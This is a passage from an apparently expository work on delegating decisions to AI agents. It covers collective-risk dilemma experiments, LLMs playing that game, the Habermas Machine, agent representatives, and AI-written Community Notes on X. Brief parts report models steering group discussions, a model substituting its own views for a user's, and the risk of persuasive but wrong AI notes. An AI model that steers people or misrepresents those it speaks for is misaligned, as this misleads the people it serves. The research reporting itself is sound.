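Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, had some participants select a program before the game to play for them. Some chose from five programs. Three of these gave a fixed amount (0, 2 or 4), one gave only when the other players had not given too much, and one gave only when the other players had given enough. Others configured a program themselves. None could change their program once the game had begun.

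| Group | Reached the target |
|---|---|
| Six people playing for themselves | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Six programs that participants had chosen | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Six programs that participants had configured | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Three people and three programs | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues think the programs worked as commitment devices, which hold people to a plan they made earlier. A person who sees another player give nothing in round three may feel betrayed and stop giving, even though this makes everyone's loss more likely. A program chosen in advance can keep contributing. The participants also seem to have wanted the group to succeed, since the program that never gave anything was chosen less often than a model of people's earlier behaviour had predicted.

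The mixed groups did little better than people alone, although their programs came from groups that had succeeded. People in these groups also tended to misjudge the programs. In the groups that failed, 80% of the human players thought people had contributed more than the programs, when the programs had contributed very slightly more.

The samples were small. If delegation made no difference, a gap this large between people who played for themselves and people who used programs would still appear by chance about one time in five. The groups who played for themselves also came from an earlier experiment. Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021) add in the study's preprint, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, that most participants were university students and that COVID-19 prevented further sessions.

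### A larger experiment with a different result

Some of the same researchers later ran a larger experiment with 460 people, reported in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025). Participants played in groups of four, with a target of 80 and a 50% risk of loss. In the first game, 42 of the 71 groups that delegated reached the target (59%), compared with 37 of the 44 groups that played for themselves (84%).

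When players could give 0, 2 or 4 units a round, groups that delegated put more into the pot than groups that played for themselves, averaging almost 92 units. They succeeded only about as often because their totals varied so much that some groups gave far more than necessary and others fell short. When players could also give 1 or 3 units, about half of the delegating groups succeeded, compared with 91% of the others.

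People who play for themselves can correct a shortfall during the game. Suppose three players give 2 units every round and the fourth gives 1. At that rate they will finish with 70 units, 10 short of the target of 80. After eight rounds the pot holds 56 units, and they still have time to add the other 24. Participants could program a delegate to respond to the other players' contributions and the size of the pot, but they had to anticipate the shortfall before the game began.

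The advantage of delegation appeared when the researchers unexpectedly offered a second game. Delegators whose group had failed increased their contributions, whereas groups that had failed while playing for themselves tended to give less than those that had succeeded. Only seven groups playing for themselves had failed, so this comparison is rather weak. Giving up was also a reasonable choice, because at a 50% risk a group that gives nothing keeps an average of 20 units per player, the same as each would keep after contributing an equal share.

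The two experiments suggest that committing in advance can stop people from giving up on a group, but also takes away their chance to correct mistakes. Losing that chance may have mattered less in the 2022 experiment because the higher risk and larger groups made it harder for people to cooperate on their own. The researchers changed several things between the two experiments, so they cannot say which change mattered most.

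### LLMs in the same dilemma

Participants in these experiments used simple programs whose rules they could choose or set. An LLM brings habits of its own. In their October 2026 study, Huynh and colleagues had five models play the six-player game at risks from zero to 100%. When all six players were copies of the same model, the results were:

| Model | Units given per player at zero risk | Games that reached the target, all risks | Average units kept, all risks |
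|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

The best possible average was 25.5 units. Every model except Grok gave roughly an equal share at every risk above zero, even when the risk was too small to justify it. At a 10% risk, players keep an average of 36 units each if they give nothing, compared with 20 if they all give an equal share. Only GPT-5.6 Luna gave nothing at zero risk, when there was no loss to prevent.

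The original prompt called the pot a "climate account" and said that the group "must" reach the target, but more neutral wording made little difference. When told that only their own payoff mattered, most models gave much less at zero risk, but only Luna went from giving little at a 10% risk to giving an equal share at 90%. Claude, Gemini and Luna could usually identify which strategy paid more when the researchers asked them separately, but this hardly affected how much they gave.

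Qwen usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. If five players give 20 units each and the sixth stops one round early, the pot holds 118 units, 2 short of the target, and all six may lose their savings. Groups of six Gemini models always reached the target, but when Qwen replaced one of them, only 11 of 30 groups did. A delegate that looks cooperative with copies of itself may therefore fail in a mixed group.

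Nobody delegated anything in this study, so it shows how these LLMs might behave as delegates but not what people would ask of them. The study tested one model from each company in a single game, and stronger models might do better.

### Commitment and moral distance

Delegation reduced honesty in the die-roll game, but it may help people keep cooperating in the dilemma. In both, people give instructions beforehand instead of making each choice themselves. Lying is easier in the die-roll game because they don't have to type the false number. In the dilemma, they can't stop contributing when another player angers them, which makes it easier to stick to a plan.

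The incentives also differ. A dishonest die report always benefits the person who wanted it. In the dilemma, a selfish program can make the group fail and its owner lose almost everything, so even people who care only about themselves have a reason to choose a cooperative one.

The form of the instruction may also matter. In the two dilemma experiments with people, participants chose or configured a program's behaviour, which is closest to setting rules in the die-roll game. Neither experiment offered a dial for maximising profit. With such a dial, a player could have asked for more money without specifying how to get it, and the program could have left others to contribute.

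Fernández Domingos and colleagues give the example of an apartment building where the tenants share solar panels and a battery, and each tenant's software decides how much power to take. A tenant might tell his software to stop drawing power when the battery falls below 30%, which would protect the neighbours even on an evening when he would have been tempted to take more. If he asks only for the lowest bill, the software may drain the battery, and he can say he never asked it to.

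### What small-stakes games leave out

Full cheating on the die rolls earned an extra 25 cents. Someone who evades real taxes may save thousands of euros but also risks a fine or prosecution. Higher stakes could make cheating more or less common, and the experiments cannot show which. Other studies have found, however, that cheating in the die-roll game predicts fare-dodging on public transport. That supports using the game to compare ways of giving instructions, but it does not justify applying the game's 15% honesty rate to companies or taxpayers.

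The participants also did not have to answer for their instructions. A manager who tells an LLM to maximise profit may later have to explain that instruction to an auditor or a court. Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than asking a person. A vague instruction may protect the manager less if he expects someone to read it. The games were too short to show whether people become more careful after a delegate causes harm, or get used to not knowing how it achieves its results.

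In the dilemma, players could respond to one another's contributions, but they had no chance to discuss and agree on how much each should contribute. Real groups often agree on this beforehand, and a machine can now help draft their common position.

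## The Habermas Machine: a model that drafts a group's common position

People who want to act together need a position they can all act on, and a majority vote does not always give them one. Suppose the four hundred people whom the city wrongly refused help with rent elect a committee of three to decide whether to sue. All three members agree that the group should sue if and only if the city broke the law and the claimants can prove their losses.

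| Member | The city broke the law | The claimants can prove their losses | Sue the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent, but majority voting leads the committee to accept both reasons for suing and then refuse to sue. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Even if no member's opinion changes, the committee will sue if it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, but not if it votes only on the conclusion.

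The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee consistent answers to connected questions if it treats all members equally and settles every question in the same way, from the votes on that question alone. In their book *Group Agency* (2011), they infer that a group with collective agency, or "group agent", needs a procedure for its reasons as well as its conclusions. Such a procedure may commit the group to a position most of its members reject. The committee might treat its votes on the premises as binding and sue, although two of its three members are against suing. Or it might notice the contradiction and reopen one of the votes.

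The committee's reasons matter as soon as circumstances change. Suppose the committee votes only on whether to sue, and decides not to. A week later the city offers a small payment if the claimants accept that it acted lawfully. The committee's chair cannot tell from the vote how to reply, because the committee never settled whether the city broke the law.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts what it does. This test does not look at the group's reasons, but a committee whose decision depends on which question somebody happens to put to the vote would probably do badly on it too.

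### From five opinions to one statement

The Habermas Machine is a system of language models from Google DeepMind that drafts a common position for a group. Its name refers to Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on questions such as whether the UK should lower the voting age to 16. For each question, the procedure was:

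1. The members, usually five, each spent five minutes writing an opinion in private. The average opinion was 65 words long.
2. A language model wrote a number of candidate group statements based on all the opinions.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the candidates, based on what that member had written.
4. The system combined the predicted rankings as if they were votes and showed the members the statements that did best.
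5. The members ranked these statements themselves, then wrote private critiques of the winner.
6. The system used the critiques to draft revised statements, and the members ranked those.

Finally, the members chose between the winning first draft and the winning revision. The whole process took about 15 minutes.

The members vote in steps 5 and 6, but step 4 is a simulated election. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the system infers people's preferences there instead of asking for them. This saves the members a lot of reading, since there may be 32 candidate drafts, but a wrong prediction can remove one they would have liked, and they would never know it had existed.

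The system counts the rankings with a method that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. Suppose three members want to keep a library open and each has a different favourite among three almost identical drafts, while two members prefer a draft that closes it. If only first choices counted, the closure draft would win with two votes, and the others would get one each. In a ranked count, each of the three drafts beats the closure draft by three votes to two. This matters because a language model can easily produce the same idea in several slightly different wordings.

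Voting on whole statements also deals with part of the discursive dilemma. Suppose the claimants' committee has one draft for each member's view. B and C both want to avoid a lawsuit, so they rank A's draft last, and it loses to each of the others. A's ranking decides between the remaining two, and A prefers B's draft, which says that the city broke the law but the claimants cannot prove their losses. The committee has a consistent statement, but two of its three members think the reason it gives is false. A model could instead write that the committee opposes suing but disagrees about why. That would be more accurate, but the chair still would not know how to answer the city's offer. The procedure also handles each question separately, so it does not check a new statement against the group's earlier ones.

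### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly made one person in each group the mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. They also agreed with it more strongly, and this held after the researchers controlled for the machine's statements being longer.

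The mediators were not professionals, and they had no chance to revise their statements after hearing critiques. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

The critiques improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version in about two thirds of cases. In a separate experiment, they ranked revisions based on their critiques above revisions written without them, so they were not just favouring the latest version.

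Groups were less divided afterwards. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the shares of members on each side, so a 3–2 split scores 20 points (60% − 40%) and a 4–1 split scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. One person joining the majority in a 3–2 group adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such change in every five discussions.

Reading other people's opinions did not have this effect on its own, since agreement stayed the same in 75 groups whose members rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. However, views also converged when the group preferred the human mediator's statement, so the effect may come from having a mediator, human or machine, who proposes a common text.

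The results for minorities are mixed. Tessler and colleagues used another language model to rate how far each text agreed or disagreed with the question. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first drafts and 36% after the critiques. But group members moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29–32% of discussions and the minority in 20–26%.

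A lone dissenter may do worse than these averages suggest. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) used the same mediator and observed that it tended to disregard critiques that differed greatly from the rest. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) argues that a voting rule for such a system should guarantee minorities some influence in every possible discussion. Majority voting gives no such guarantee. Under the Schulze method, which the system uses to count rankings, a draft that three of five members rank first always wins, however much the other two dislike it.

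Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. It met for three one-hour sessions in spring 2023 and considered nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. Participants heard no expert testimony, which a citizens' assembly would normally include. Every group used the machine, so nobody knows how much an ordinary discussion would have changed their views.

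### An older model and later evidence

The Habermas Machine ran on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, which the researchers trained further on participants' ratings and rankings. They found that it did better at this task than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that they had only given instructions. A current model with the same training might do better than Chinchilla. The simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements. A chatbot that only summarises everyone's opinions leaves out that step, so the 56% figure is not evidence about such chatbots.

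There does not seem to be an independent replication. The closest later experiments instead tested a language model that takes part in a live text chat. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), 879 people in two studies discussed how to divide a total of $7,200 in real money between charities. The model did not significantly improve consensus in either study, but participants still preferred the discussions it facilitated, mainly because these felt more inclusive. Participation was no more equal, however, by any of the studies' measures. The researchers also found measurable steering by the model.

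These results are compatible with the 2024 experiments, because a chat facilitator does a different job from a system that writes and tests drafts. But they are a reason not to rely on participants' satisfaction to measure fairness. People may also view such a system less favourably before they have tried it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) contrasts DeepMind's results with a study that asked 1,850 people in Germany how useful AI would be for various tasks in a deliberation, without showing them anything an AI system had written.

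### Judging drafts instead of negotiating

In an ordinary negotiation, members write the text by making offers to one another. For example, one of the tenants who share solar panels and a battery works nights, and might offer her evening share of the power in return for more in the morning. A neighbour can accept, ask for something else or find out how much she needs the morning power. With the Habermas Machine, she would write the offer in her opinion, and the model might include the trade in a draft. Her neighbours would then rank the draft without having spoken to her.

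She is still in the loop, because a statement does not become the group's until the members vote for it. She can also check more than the caseworker who could not open the pay slips, because she knows whether the draft matches her own opinion. But she has not read the others' opinions, so she cannot tell whether the draft represents them or whether the model added a concern that nobody had.

In private mediation, people may be more honest because their neighbours are not watching, and a confident speaker cannot dominate. But they don't build trust in one another. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) accept in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that without that trust, a policy everyone supports in principle may fail in practice. The tenants could all endorse a rule against draining the battery and still break it on a cold evening because they expect the others to break it.

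The procedure also assumes that people write what they think. The tenant might claim that she needs twice as much power as she does, hoping to pull the drafts in her direction. Counting rankings instead of scores limits the damage, because she can't gain extra influence by exaggerating how much she dislikes a draft. But her false claim could still affect what the model writes and how it predicts her ranking. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues call for more research on such tactics and leave open whether people would take part in good faith if a real political decision depended on the result.

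### A model that chooses the rule

The Habermas Machine's designers chose its counting rule in advance. Someone who asks a general chatbot to find an option that suits everybody usually leaves that choice to the chatbot. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested what happens then. Each test gave two people's ratings of five options, and the model had to recommend one. In one case the ratings were:

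| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | **10** | 8 | 4 |
| Lower of the two | 0 | 2 | 1 | **4** | 2 |

Option C has the highest total, but the first person would be miserable with it. Option D has the highest minimum, so it leaves the less satisfied person better off than any other option. Choosing by the total and choosing by the minimum are both reasonable, and the ratings don't show which rule the two people would want. When the two people left the choice to the model, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus recommended C, and Claude Sonnet 5 recommended D.

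Du used 1,200 cases in which the two rules led to different options. Half had randomly generated ratings, and half had real film ratings from pairs of people who had seen the same films. The table shows how often each model picked the option with the highest total. In nearly all the other cases, the models picked the option with the highest minimum.

| Model | Random ratings, no instruction about the rule | Random ratings, model told to choose | Film ratings, no instruction about the rule | Film ratings, model told to choose |
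|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

In the film cases where the models could choose which rule to apply, Qwen favoured the highest total in 516 of 600 cases and Claude in 243. At least 273 pairs would therefore have received a different film from the other model. Both models could apply the rules, and gave the right answer in all 1,500 trials when Du told them which one to use. But neither had a settled rule of its own, since repeating the same request changed the recommendation in 8–20% of cases.

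When nobody mentioned the rule, the models recommended an option straight away in more than 93% of cases, so users might not have realised they had a choice. But when users said the trade-off was theirs to decide and asked the model to consult them, it almost always explained what each approach would lead to and asked which they preferred.

The study covers only pairs of people with numerical ratings, and the film viewers had never tried to choose a film together. A model that drafts a statement for five people has more freedom, because it can change the options as well as choose between them. Fixing the counting rule in advance, as DeepMind did, removes one source of arbitrary results. Members can find out the rule and object to it. The same is true of Community Notes, where a rule for combining users' ratings decides which notes the social network X publishes. But the rule does not determine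 which drafts the model writes or how well it predicts people's rankings.

### Representatives for absent members

Drafting and ranking still take up people's time, so some researchers have tried having language models stand in for participants. Jarrett and colleagues trained models to write the critique a participant would have written. They considered a model a good representative if the group ended up with a statement worth as much to its members as the one they would have reached themselves, even if the model didn't use the participant's words.

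In one example, a participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger of the two trained models produced a critique that made the same point. Without the training, its critique questioned whether there should be a wealth tax at all, and the smaller trained model's critique only approved of the draft. When critiques from trained models replaced all the participants' own, the predicted approval of the final statement hardly fell. Another model made that prediction, and the participants never judged the models that stood in for them. Jarrett and colleagues intended the models for simulations and did not advocate using them in place of people who are accountable for a decision.

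*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) puts the idea into practice on a public website. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. It can then join discussions by itself, submit an opinion, propose a common statement and rank the proposals. The user may not know that a discussion is taking place, so she is out of the loop when her agent contributes, though she can correct or withdraw the contribution later. A weekly email invites her to check one of the agent's contributions.

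Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents, only 8 had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but the site can't distinguish users who agree with their agent from those who haven't looked. If a user corrects her agent's notes, the change affects only future discussions, not the opinions the agent has already submitted elsewhere.

The opinions that agents wrote by themselves also resembled one another more than opinions written after an interview on the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 compared with 0.649, on a scale where 1 is the most alike. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own view of a topic was replacing the information it had about the user. Longer notes did not help. The comparison is tentative because only 33 opinions followed an interview.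 If Low and colleagues are right, a hundred agents could agree mainly because they run on similar models.

A group may also reach agreement by settling for a vague statement. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a common statement and had two language models judge the results. The site's own method, in which agents write and rank the proposals, best represented the agents' opinions. But its statements averaged only about 2 on a scale from 1 (a pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy). The tenants, for example, might all agree that they should share the battery fairly and still not know who may use it on Tuesday evening.

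### Is the agreement the group's own?

Some critics think the problem is more basic than errors in representation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation. On Volpe's reading, Habermas, after whom the machine is named, did not think discussion should aim at consensus. Oleart and Palomo Hernández add that treating disagreement as a technical problem takes the politics out of it. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues more moderately that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation.

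Members of the claimants' committee could learn less from each other if a model drafts their common position. If B has to persuade A that the claimants cannot prove their losses, A may fetch a box of bank statements and change B's mind. Whichever of them is persuaded learns something, and both can later explain the committee's decision. If B sends the objection to a model instead, A may see only a new sentence about "practical difficulties", which each of them can accept for different reasons while they still disagree about whether the claimants can prove their losses.

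Supporters reply that most people never get to take part in a discussion like that. If each of the four hundred claimants spoke for three minutes, the meeting would last 20 hours. Tessler and colleagues (2026) describe a public consultation in the United States that took 20 years to produce a widely praised system for allocating donor kidneys. Organisers can keep a discussion small, which leaves most people out, or replace it with a vote, where nobody has to consider anyone else's reasons.

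The experiments tested the machine only on groups of up to five people. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing a large group into tables of about ten, finding a common statement at each table and then combining the statements in further rounds. For the claimants, that would mean 40 table statements, four combined ones and a final one. Each person could check what had happened to her own table's statement. But a view held by three people at every table would be a minority view at all 40, and could disappear in the first round even though 120 people shared it.

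The objection is also too demanding if it makes mutual persuasion a condition for every group position. The singers who lost the choir's vote on its programme still treat the result as the choir's decision. On List and Pettit's account, a group can have a position of its own without everyone being convinced, but it must be able to keep that position consistent with its other commitments. A stronger objection to a machine-written statement would be that nobody in the group could explain it or would stick to it. The 2024 experiments cannot show how common that is, because participants did not have to act on their statements. Researchers could ask members a month later why their group took its position and whether they had kept to it, then compare their answers with those from groups that had negotiated face to face.

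How useful the machine is also depends on what the group could do without it. Three committee members who can easily meet in person have little reason to use it, but four hundred claimants have more, especially those who work nights or find it hard to speak in public. The machine could collect the claimants' opinions and show the committee where they agree, and the committee could then argue about the rest in person. The committee would still have to vote on whether the claimants can prove their losses, because a draft that everyone likes may have left that question out.

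## Community Notes: machines write, people rate

Community Notes is a programme on the social network X in which volunteers correct misleading posts. Some write short notes with links to sources, and others rate those notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note publicly only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. A rule combines the separate ratings into one decision, so the volunteers don't have to meet or negotiate. Since September 2025 software has also written notes, but only people may rate them.

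### From ratings to a published note

When the programme began in 2021, under the name Birdwatch, X published notes by majority, so a political camp could push its notes through by outnumbering the other side. On 28 February 2022 X switched to a "bridging" algorithm, which rewards agreement between people whose past ratings differ. The model at its core, first published in *Birdwatch* (2022), predicts every rating:

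predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Leniency is a rater's general tendency to call notes helpful. The algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint as a number, so people who regularly disagree end up on opposite sides of zero. It uses only their ratings, and nobody asks them about their politics. In practice, negative values correspond closely to left-leaning rating patterns and positive values to right-leaning ones, according to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026).

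Suppose a post claims that ambulances have taken twice as long to arrive since a city built cycle lanes. One note blames the delays on selfish drivers. Another cites the ambulance service, whose average response time rose from 8.1 to 8.3 minutes. Ninety supporters of cycle lanes rate both notes helpful, while ten opponents rate only the second helpful. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that the old rule required 84% of raters to mark a note helpful. Both notes would have passed under that rule.

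Now let the overall mean be 0.5, everyone's leniency 0, the supporters' viewpoint 1 and the opponents' viewpoint −1. These values reproduce the ratings exactly:

| Note | Helpfulness | Note's viewpoint | Supporters' rating | Opponents' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish drivers | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0 + (1 × 0.5) = 1 | 0.5 + 0 + (−1 × 0.5) = 0 |
| Response times | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 + 0.5 + (1 × 0) = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 + (−1 × 0) = 1 |

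The supporters' enthusiasm for the first note goes into its viewpoint term, and another thousand supporters would not make it more helpful.

If only the supporters had rated that note, a helpfulness of 0.5 would explain their ratings just as well as a viewpoint of 0.5. To choose between such explanations, the algorithm penalises large values, and it penalises helpfulness five times as heavily (0.15) as viewpoint (0.03). The lowest-penalty combination that fits the ratings is a helpfulness of about 0.08 and a viewpoint of about 0.42, so praise from one side alone raises the note's helpfulness score very little.

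X publishes a note if its helpfulness is at least 0.40, a threshold that *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) also gives. A note at −0.08 or below counts as not helpful, and a note between those values needs more ratings. X also withholds notes with a viewpoint term above 0.5 or below −0.5, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025). In the example, only the note about response times would appear. These thresholds may not apply to every note, because X announced a pilot of a new scoring method in November 2025, according to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025).

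Unlike Robodebt recipients, outsiders can check X's decisions because X releases the code and the ratings. *Request a Note* (2025) reproduced the statuses of 99.7% of the notes.

The new rule may also have changed how people rate. Bertani and colleagues found that contributors split less cleanly into two camps after the switch, although the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. The researchers could not rule out other changes on the platform at the time as the cause.

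### The arrival of AI writers

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (June 2025), Li, De and colleagues proposed that both people and LLMs write notes but only people rate them. Several of the researchers worked on Community Notes at X. They argued that people trust the notes because of who rates them, regardless of who drafts them. Developers could also train models on the ratings to write notes that appeal to people with different views.

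X announced on 1 July 2025 that it would admit AI writers (Bloomberg Law, *X Will Deploy AI to Write Community Notes, Expand Fact-Checking*, 2025), and the first began in September. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by people who run the programme at SpaceXAI, sets out the rules. A new AI writer must first produce 50 notes that pass automated checks, such as whether the links work. Its daily limit then depends on its score, which is its published notes minus its rejected ones, divided by all its notes. A score of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

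AI writers quickly took over much of the work, according to outside analyses of X's public data. The earliest figure comes from *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), an article in the journalism review CJR. The longest study is *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), written for R Street, a think tank that opposes stricter regulation of platforms. The news site Indicator gives a count for May 2026. SpaceXAI's figure for June covers only the Community Writer, an AI writer that the company runs.

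| Period | Share of published notes written by AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 5–10% a day, from eight accounts | CJR |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | 13.9% | Purnell |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | 50.3%, from eight accounts | Indicator |
| June 2026 | 52%, from the Community Writer alone | Miller and colleagues |

In Purnell's data, X published 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. Much of that gap may come from the choice of posts. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have flagged, and their limits give them a reason to skip unpromising ones, whereas people can write about any post. Li and Bakker compared 1,614 notes by their own AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, and X published a smaller share of the AI notes (13.1%, compared with 18.0% of the human notes).

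That comparison was also unfair to the AI writer because the AI had to wait until enough users had flagged a post. Its notes therefore often arrived later and received fewer ratings (a median of 22, compared with 51). Having few ratings lowers a note's score, because there is less evidence to outweigh the same penalty on large values. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher for helpfulness (0.21, compared with 0.18).

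Raters' preference for the AI notes varied with their politics. On the scale from 0 to 1, the estimated advantage was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters but only 0.01 among right-leaning ones. The raters' comments suggest that they found the AI notes more neutral and better sourced. In Purnell's data, their most common complaint about AI notes was that the post did not need a note.

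The median time from submission to verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones, a difference that could be due to chance. By June 2026 the Community Writer submitted its note first on 60% of the posts where somebody else also proposed one, but its notes still had to wait for ratings. Delay matters because about half of a post's reposts come within six hours.

### From authors to judges

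Contributors once chose which posts to correct and wrote the corrections. They can still write notes, and users can request them, but raters increasingly judge text written by a few programs. People must approve every note X publishes, but they don't review everything it leaves out.

In June 2026 the Community Writer submitted a note in about one in six of the cases where it had drafted one. Other models rejected the rest as unlikely to succeed. The system also deletes a submitted note, sometimes after only three ratings, if it predicts that raters will not approve it. As with the Habermas Machine's simulated election, a wrong prediction can remove a text before most people have seen it. Contributors can write a replacement, but only if they notice that a note is missing.

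According to Miller and colleagues, 42% of posts with a published note had only AI notes, and 30% had only human ones. They interpret the 42% as a sign that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. That may be true of some posts, but others might not have attracted a human writer even without an AI note.

In February 2026, X also introduced Collaborative Notes, in which its model Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok may revise it. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) found that the suggestions improved the notes, especially when they challenged the main claim. But only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. The median collaborative note had five raters. Only 41% of those who rated a first version returned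 for the second, so each revision depended largely on new raters.

Drafts can also cause harm before the raters reach a decision. In October 2025 an AI writer drafted a note that falsely dated a video of a Boston protest to 2017. X's system never approved the note, but CJR reports that screenshots of it spread and that Senator Ted Cruz relied on them in a post he later deleted.

### More notes than ratings

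Purnell's dataset contains 35.5 million ratings and 423,915 notes, an average of about 84 ratings per note. The ratings are spread unevenly because raters choose what to rate, and notes on popular posts attract far more attention. A note needs roughly ten ratings to be published, and in June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten.

Suppose people write 2,000 notes a day and give 170,000 ratings, which is close to the average in Purnell's data. If 300 notes on popular posts get 153,000 of those ratings, the other 1,700 notes get 17,000. Now suppose AI writers add 1,700 more notes on less popular posts, while the number of ratings stays the same.

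| Less popular posts | Before | With AI writers |
|---|---|---|
| Notes per day | 1,700 | 3,400 |
| Ratings available | 17,000 | 17,000 |
| Average ratings per note | 10 | 5 |
| Most notes that can get ten ratings | 1,700 | 1,700 |

Twice as many notes compete for the same 1,700 places. Four AI writers at their limit could submit 2,000 notes a day, more than enough to use up the available ratings. New notes might attract some extra ratings, but people have limited time to rate them.

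The AI notes can help if they are better. Suppose 10% of the human notes with ten ratings are good enough to publish, which gives 170 published notes. If AI notes take half of the places and 20% of them are good enough, the total rises to 255:

(850 × 10%) + (850 × 20%) = 255

This is why Miller and colleagues filter and delete notes so heavily. The Community Writer produced 52% of published notes while using 22% of the ratings. Purnell also found that AI writers needed 304 ratings per published note, compared with 908 for people.

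When the software company's reviewers fell behind, unreviewed code went live, but an unrated note stays hidden. A shortage of raters therefore mainly keeps useful corrections from the public. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* defines the suppression rate as the share of helpful notes that X fails to publish. This rate corresponds to f in the review formula, and more notes can raise it even if every rater is careful.

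### Do raters reward fluent text?

Li and colleagues warned in their 2025 proposal that models trained on ratings might learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong. That warning matters more now that SpaceXAI trains one of its models on what raters have found helpful.

Raters have stopped some obvious errors. CJR found AI notes from 2025 that described Donald Trump as a private citizen or said his presidency had ended in 2021, and X published neither. In Li and Bakker's study, AI notes received higher ratings. Raters may have preferred them because the research was better, or because neutral wording and a list of sources made them look reliable. The ratings alone can't show which, but fact-checkers could examine a random sample of published notes without knowing who wrote them, then compare the error rates of AI and human notes.

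### Are human writers leaving?

The number of human notes was fairly steady until March 2026, at roughly 62,000 to 70,000 in most months. Purnell's March total is lower, about 54,000, because he downloaded the data on the 23rd, but the daily rate had hardly changed. AI writers still produced only about an eighth of all notes that month, so these figures cannot show how people reacted once AI wrote half of the notes X published.

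People may now write fewer published notes than they did before AI writers joined. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of published notes rose by 86% between the start of September 2025, just before the first AI writer, and September 2026. X therefore now publishes 186 notes for every 100 it published before. If the Community Writer's share was still 52%, it wrote about 97 of the 186, leaving at most 89 for people and all other AI writers.

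That would be a fall of at least 11% in published human notes, but this estimate combines a June share with a September total. It also doesn't prove that anyone left, because people may write as much as before and lose ratings to AI notes that arrived first. Researchers could follow individual contributors to see whether they write less after AI writers start covering their usual subjects.

### Do raters ask a chatbot?

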